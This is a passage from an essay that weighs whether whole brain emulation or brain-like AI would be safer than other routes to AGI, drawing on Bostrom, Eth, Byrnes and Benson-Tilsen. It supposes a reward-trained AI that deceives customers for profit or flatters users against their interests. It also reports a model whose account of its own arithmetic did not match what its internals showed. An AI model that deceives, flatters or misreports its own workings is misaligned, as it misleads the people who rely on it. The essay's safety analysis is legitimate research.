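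Even 7 months looks too short. If 16,000 microscopes take a year to complete a scan, finishing in two to four months would require 48,000 to 96,000. AGI could help design the factories, and companies could build the microscopes while researchers studied neurons, but industry would start out making only a few hundred a year. Slow learning would also be hard to test in time, because a team can't find out in four months whether an emulated mouse still behaves normally after a year unless the emulation runs faster than a real mouse. A cautious team might also test emulated monkeys before scanning a person.

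An unexpected scanning method could make uploading possible sooner. The essay argues that this is unlikely because any method would have to extract petabytes of detail from a whole brain, and no known signal can carry that much out of living tissue without damaging it. This is a good argument against scanning a living person quickly, but a weaker one against faster imaging of preserved tissue, where researchers have already made large improvements.

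If AGI arrived at the end of 2027 and uploading took another 7 to 20 months, the earliest upload would come between mid-2028 and the second half of 2029. This is far earlier than Schons's date of the late 2040s, and it would require someone to start spending billions of dollars on uploading almost immediately. A delay of several years after AGI is more plausible, since the people in charge of such powerful systems would have many other uses for them.

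## Is neuromorphic AI intrinsically risky?

Uploads will probably arrive too late to affect the safety of the first AGI, but brain-inspired AI might arrive in time. Some writers on AI risk, including contributors to LessWrong, consider neuromorphic AI the most dangerous of the three routes. They worry that it could match a person's abilities without caring about people, and that its builders might not understand it well enough to predict what it would do.

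### Bostrom's argument

The claim that neuromorphic AI is intrinsically risky goes back largely to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom wanted the builders of the first human-level AI to understand it deeply, ideally well enough to prove theorems about its behaviour. In the article on five routes to superintelligence, Bostrom compares copying from the brain to copying a classmate's exam answers, which takes less understanding than working them out. The article makes the same objection to brute-force methods, such as evolving programs by random variation and selection.

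People could also build an emulation without understanding how the brain thinks. But a good emulation would have the motives of the person it copied, whereas Bostrom expected neuromorphic AI to lack human motives by default.

Bostrom expects neuromorphic designs to be less safe than de novo ones on average, but accepts that some de novo designs would be less safe than some neuromorphic ones. His claim is therefore weaker than saying that neuromorphic AI is intrinsically risky.

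Part of the claim may also be true by definition. Bostrom suggests that a machine should count as an emulation if it reproduces a person's values or their full range of mental tendencies. By that standard, a brain-inspired AI with human values might not count as neuromorphic. If neuromorphic AI instead means any AI that takes some of its working principles from the brain, its values depend on what its builders copy.

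### Eth's J-curve

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, turned the argument into a graph of how safe an AI is likely to be against how closely it resembles a human brain. De novo AI is on the left, neuromorphic AI in the middle and emulation on the right. The J-shaped curve falls at first, then rises above its starting point.

Eth obtained this shape by adding two curves. The first falls steadily because Eth assumes that a more brain-like AI is messier and therefore harder to align with any values its builders choose. Eth also assumes that only a close copy of a brain contains human values, so the second curve stays low and then rises steeply towards the right.

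Eth gives no numbers, but an invented formula can show what the dip depends on. Let s be the resemblance to a brain, from 0 for de novo AI to 1 for a perfect emulation. Suppose messiness reduces safety by 4s units and human values increase it by 10s⁴.

| Resemblance (s) | Both assumptions hold (10s⁴ − 4s) | Human values arrive steadily (10s − 4s) | Brain-like AI is no messier (10s⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|
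| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | −1.4 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 10.0 |

Neuromorphic AI is less safe than both de novo AI and whole brain emulation only if de novo AI is more orderly than brain-like AI and most human values appear only when the copy of the brain is nearly complete.

A single scale of resemblance also doesn't show which features of the brain an AI copies. An AI that copies the brain's learning rules and one that copies its social instincts could be at the same point on the graph and behave very differently.

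### Trained AI is untidy too

Today's leading AI models get their abilities from training, which sets billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. In 2014, people could still picture de novo AI as a program whose developers had written and understood every part.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's older models, affected one another as it answered a question. They then tested their explanation by suppressing some of the features. When the model added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. The team said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

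Nobody can prove theorems about the general behaviour of a system like this, so de novo AI has lost much of the advantage that Bostrom and Eth attributed to it. Neuromorphic AI on an ordinary computer would also be much easier to study than a brain. Its developers could record every simulated neuron, repeat an experiment from exactly the same starting point, and change one connection at a time.

Brain-like AI might still be harder to check if it kept learning after release, as Flourish plans, because people would no longer be using the same system that developers had tested. But a language model that kept learning would pose the same risk.

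David Jilk, Seth Herd and colleagues argued in 2017 that nobody could fully verify any kind of AGI, because the world is too unpredictable for anyone to check every action in advance. They thought neuromorphic AI might even have an advantage, since people could use their knowledge of human psychology to anticipate its behaviour. They proposed giving it basic social drives, such as a desire to care for others.

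One of them has since decided this is not enough. Social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, and people who have them still commit atrocities when their society no longer restrains them. The comparison with people may be more useful for finding dangers than for ruling them out. *Position Paper* (2025) similarly argues that expectations about the safety of AGI agents should draw much more on animals and humans, the only general intelligences that exist so far.

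### The reward function in brain-like AGI

Steven Byrnes has written one of the most detailed accounts of how brain-like AGI could be dangerous. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, acquires nearly all its knowledge during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger, curiosity and the desire for company.

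The steering subsystem works roughly like a reward function in AI, which calculates a score that the rest of the system learns to increase. A developer who copied only the learning subsystem would have to supply a different reward function. If it rewarded the AI for making money, for example, the AI would learn about people because they affect its income. It might learn to help customers, but also to deceive them when that paid better, and nothing in the reward function would make it feel guilty for doing so.

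On this account, compassion comes from particular innate drives, not from intelligence itself. An AI could therefore learn as well as a person yet be as callous as a psychopath. Whether it was dangerous would depend on its reward function and on what it learned from that function, which could differ from what the developers wanted. An AI rewarded for pleasing its users might come to value their approval even when its advice was bad for them.

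One possible solution is to give the AI human-like social drives. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* considers how to transfer such drives into software and describes two ways a person might come to take pride in knowing everything about Disney princesses. They might admire older children who are interested in the subject, or they might love the films first and gradually make that love part of how they see themselves. The second way may also be how some people come to care about finding and sharing the truth, a trait developers might want in an AI.

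The example also shows that an adult's values depend on much more than drives. Two people with the same drives can end up caring about different things, so an AI with human drives would still need suitable experiences. Byrnes still treats the problem as unsolved in *New version of Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety*, which introduces the 2026 revision of his main series on the subject.

If Byrnes is right, developers could in principle copy the social drives behind human values long before they could copy a whole brain, which would remove the dip in Eth's curve. In practice they have more reason to copy the learning algorithm first, because it would make their products more capable immediately. The danger then comes from the order in which developers copy parts of the brain, and they could choose a different order.

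### Does emulation research lead to neuromorphic AI?

Bostrom also worried that people trying to build a safe emulation might produce neuromorphic AI by accident. This is an example of what he calls technology coupling, in which work on one technology tends to produce another.

In 2026 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on AI risk, argued similarly that research aimed at whole brain emulation is harmful by default. Benson-Tilsen thinks a true human emulation would be very valuable, since it could become far more capable while keeping human values. But researchers would first have partial emulations, anything from an accurate long-term model of one neuron to a working piece of cortex, and AI developers could use these without the rest. Benson-Tilsen expects a project to do harm if it solves anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the problem, and to do good only if it solves nearly all of it.

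Machine learning could make an emulation even less like the person it is based on. Suppose a team can model how neurons signal but not how synapses change over several hours. It might fill the gap with an artificial learning rule, trained until the whole model works well. Usefulness is much easier to measure than resemblance to a person, so the training would mostly improve the model's abilities. The emulation might behave like the original person for 30 seconds, then become less human as it learned.

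Lappalainen and colleagues' fly network is a harmless example of the same problem, because some trained versions did their task well even though one type of cell responded to the wrong direction.

Benson-Tilsen considers several ways to avoid releasing dangerous partial results:

- **Keeping the project secret.** This would be difficult for a large project lasting many years.
- **Copying the brain without studying how it works.** Any tool that could copy a whole brain could copy a useful part of one earlier.
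- **Leaving out the rules for learning.** The emulation might then act like a person for about a minute, but would be little more useful than a language model.

One objection is that AI companies are progressing so quickly without neuroscience that partial emulations would add little. Benson-Tilsen replies that if an emulation could do something important that AI could not, researchers must already have put that ability into software, where others could take it. Such leaks would matter most if governments halted other AI development, because emulation research could undermine the halt.

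Partial emulations will almost certainly come before whole ones, since every model described so far is partial. It is much less certain how much they would help AI developers. Neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI, and Benson-Tilsen thinks this is because neuroscientists still understand so little. That may be right, but then past experience can't confirm or refute the warning.

### Mapping human drives

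Byrnes agrees that a project that could create a true human emulation would produce dangerous knowledge first. But he thinks some of the research, especially whole-brain wiring maps, would do more good than harm.

The brain's learning algorithm and its innate drives are separate research targets. Byrnes thinks the cortex uses a fairly uniform learning algorithm, so researchers can study it in small samples. Neuroscientists have already published thousands of studies of such samples, as well as a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A whole-brain map would add little to this evidence. It would also show the brain at only one moment, so it would reveal more about what an animal had learned than about how it learned.

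The steering subsystem is different because it contains a few thousand groups of neurons with specialised functions, such as tracking loneliness. Byrnes estimates that laboratories carefully describe about ten of these groups each year. At that rate, describing 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A wiring map could show researchers which groups to study first if they wanted to understand compassion, though it would not explain what each group does.

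Benson-Tilsen's first main reply is that a published map could make partial emulations easier to build, for instance by helping someone enlarge a simulated mouse cortex and train it. The second is that research that avoids the question of how intelligence works may not be able to solve alignment anyway. These replies reflect a disagreement with Byrnes about how much faster AI progress to accept in return for progress on safety. Benson-Tilsen thinks AI safety researchers have often made this trade and ended up worse off, while Byrnes wants to judge each project separately.

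Byrnes's distinction is persuasive, and Bostrom had already made a similar one in 2014. He thought people who wanted to promote emulation should probably favour better scanning over better models of neural computation, because scanning would help AI developers less.

The plan's main weakness is that AGI may well arrive first. Byrnes suggests that a basic human wiring map might be ready around 2040, or after 2050 if funding were poor. Mapping only the hypothalamus could be faster, since it occupies about 4,000 cubic millimetres, or a third of one percent of the brain. If imaging the whole brain takes 16,000 microscope-years with the faster microscopes that engineers hope to build, imaging the hypothalamus would take about 53. The map would lack the far ends of connections to the rest of the brain, but it could still show many local circuits.

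### Would it speed up AI by a day?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by about a day. It expects so small an effect because neuroscience is likely to contribute little to AI progress, and the investment would be a small fraction of spending on relevant neuroscience.

The second reason is hard to reconcile with the essay's estimate that the world spends about $0.5 billion a year on basic neuroscience. A $100 million investment would be a fifth of that. The fraction is small only if the calculation covers many years of spending or uses a broader definition of neuroscience.

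An average of one day can also hide a small chance of a much larger effect. If the investment had a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing AGI forward by three years and otherwise did nothing, the average would be 1.1 days. Benson-Tilsen's argument is about this kind of breakthrough. According to the essay, Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain the calculation, and they are less polished than the main text.

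Even if the estimate were ten times too low, the average effect would be only ten days. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the money funds. A wiring map of the hypothalamus and a study of how the cortex learns might cost the same, but the cortex study would be much more likely to help someone build AGI. Flourish is already spending several times as much on finding the brain's core algorithm.

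### Can brain data make AI safer?

Some neuroscientists want to make AI safer by copying more from the brain. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), Patrick Mineault and colleagues propose several approaches, including training AI partly on recordings of brain activity and using methods from neuroscience to inspect artificial neural networks.

Researchers have tested part of this idea on image recognition. Artificial networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered in ways that people barely notice but that cause a network to misidentify them. In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues showed photographs to mice and recorded thousands of neurons in their visual cortex. They then trained an artificial network to recognise images, while also requiring that pictures that produced similar activity in the mice produce similar activity in the network. This requirement made the network harder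 to fool with adversarial examples.

In 2020 Joel Dapello and colleagues took a simpler approach, placing a fixed model of the first stage of the primate visual cortex in front of ordinary image-recognition networks. These networks also became more resistant to adversarial examples.

A later experiment suggests that such gains have a limit. In 2022 Chong Guo and colleagues designed small image changes to disrupt the responses of neurons in monkeys' visual systems. The neurons were about as easy to disrupt as units in artificial networks trained to resist such attacks. Copying individual neurons may therefore add little to what engineers can already achieve by other means.

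These experiments are evidence against the idea that every feature borrowed from the brain makes AI less safe. But they tested whether a network sees correctly, which has little to do with whether it has good goals, since an AI could use excellent vision to harm someone.

### Would uploads be safer?

An accurate upload would have a particular person's values, and psychologists could examine it with methods they already use on people. Eth also thinks early mistakes would be less dangerous with an upload than with de novo AI, because brains tolerate small disturbances and a single human-level mind could not easily take over a world of seven billion people. The upload's untidy structure would also make it hard to improve quickly.

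Brains tolerate scattered errors much better than errors that affect many cells in the same way, such as a slightly wrong version of one enzyme. If such an error changed the system's temperament only after months of learning, developers would find the change especially hard to detect.

Even a perfect copy of a human mind could be dangerous. Bostrom points out that people can be selfish and cruel, and that nobody knows how a kind person would behave if they became much more intelligent and had a chance to rule the world. Copying adds another risk, because one person's bad judgement may not matter much among a million different people, but a million copies of that person would tend to make the same mistake.

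Eth expects people to choose unusually ethical candidates for the first uploads, partly because the public would take an interest in the choice. But Eth accepts that this selection might not last in an economy like the one Hanson describes, where employers would copy whichever uploads made the most money.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI and would probably reveal little about human values that developers could not learn more easily from people and language models. By its rough estimate, nearly all the safety benefit of funding emulation today comes from a scenario in which governments halt AI worldwide until emulation is ready.

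A faithful upload of a carefully chosen person would probably still be safer than an equally powerful AI with unknown goals. It would need restrictions on copying or changing itself and on controlling important systems, though these would be harder to justify if the upload were conscious. A distorted upload would lose part of this safety advantage, and might be more dangerous than it seemed because people would expect it to behave like someone they knew.

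### The second transition

Suppose that uploads arrived first and caused no disaster. People would still have to deal with de novo AI later, because its designers are not limited by the structure of the brain and could eventually make it more powerful. Bostrom calls this the second transition. If p₁ is the chance of catastrophe when emulations arrive, and p₂ is the chance when AI follows, the total risk is:

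p₁ + (1 − p₁) × p₂

Suppose the risk would be 20 percent if AI came first.

| Scenario | Risk from emulations (p₁) | Risk from later AI (p₂) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulations make AI much safer | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Emulations make AI slightly safer | 5% | 18% | 22.1% |
| Emulations help but are risky themselves | 12% | 10% | 20.8% |

Only the first scenario is better than developing AI first. If emulations carry a 5 percent risk, they have to reduce the later risk from 20 percent to less than 15.8 percent to be worth developing first.

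Bostrom suggests emulations might do this by working on AI safety very quickly. In one example, the leading project is six months ahead of its rivals and runs its emulations 100,000 times faster than people, which gives them 50,000 years to study the problem. But an emulation on today's chips could probably run only about five times faster than a person, so it would have two and a half years. If a thousand emulations used nearly all the world's AI chips, they could do 2,500 years of work in those six months, about as much as 5,000 human researchers could do in the same time.

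Eth is more optimistic about emulations. They could give an AI human feedback faster than living people can, which might help it learn human values. Eth also argues that if a team of exceptionally able emulations could not build a safe AI, ordinary people would be even less likely to succeed. This argument is reasonable, but Eth warns that fierce competition in an economy like the one Hanson describes could lead firms to rush and neglect safeguards.

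Promoting emulation could also produce neuromorphic AI by accident, which further weakens the case for it. Suppose the risk is 30 percent for neuromorphic AI, 14.5 percent for emulation followed by AI, as in the first scenario, and 20 percent for ordinary AI. If a push for emulation always ended in either emulation or neuromorphic AI, it would have to produce emulation at least about 65 percent of the time to be safer than ordinary AI.

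Bostrom found the emulation route attractive only under several conditions. One was great pessimism about people's ability to make AI safe, and another was that emulation and AI were likely to arrive at about the same time. The timing condition now looks false, since even optimistic forecasts put human emulation in the late 2040s. More funding might bring emulation forward by years and still leave it behind AI.

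### The order of discoveries

The danger from emulation also depends on which of the necessary technologies arrives last. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg argued that emulation would probably be safer if it came early, while computers were still slow. The first emulations would then be few and expensive, and society would have time to adapt. If scanning or neuroscience were the last obstacle, powerful computers would already exist, and people could run huge numbers of emulations almost immediately.

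If the first emulation were finished when the world had a thousand times as much suitable computing power as in 2026, the world could run about a million emulations. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, also questions whether emulation would bring slower change than AI. Progress could be abrupt if a nearly complete emulation could do very little but a complete one could do most jobs.

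Eckersley and Sandberg thought the risk would also depend on computer security. If thieves could easily take over other people's processors, they could run stolen or copied minds on them, which might upset the balance of power between countries. Eckersley and Sandberg favoured open research if computers could be made secure.

They also thought, with less confidence, that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understood them. This fits Bostrom's preference for scanning and Byrnes's for wiring maps. Eth instead recommends developing tiny probes that can measure activity inside the synapses of living brains. Eth argues that emulation needs these probes and neuromorphic AI probably does not, so better probes would help emulation catch up.

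That advice made more sense when the two technologies seemed likely to arrive close together. Probes that could measure how synapses change would also help reveal the brain's learning rules, which Byrnes considers the most dangerous part to copy. Wiring maps are therefore the safer investment for now. But an emulation cannot learn without the learning rules, so researchers who avoid studying them will also delay the first upload.
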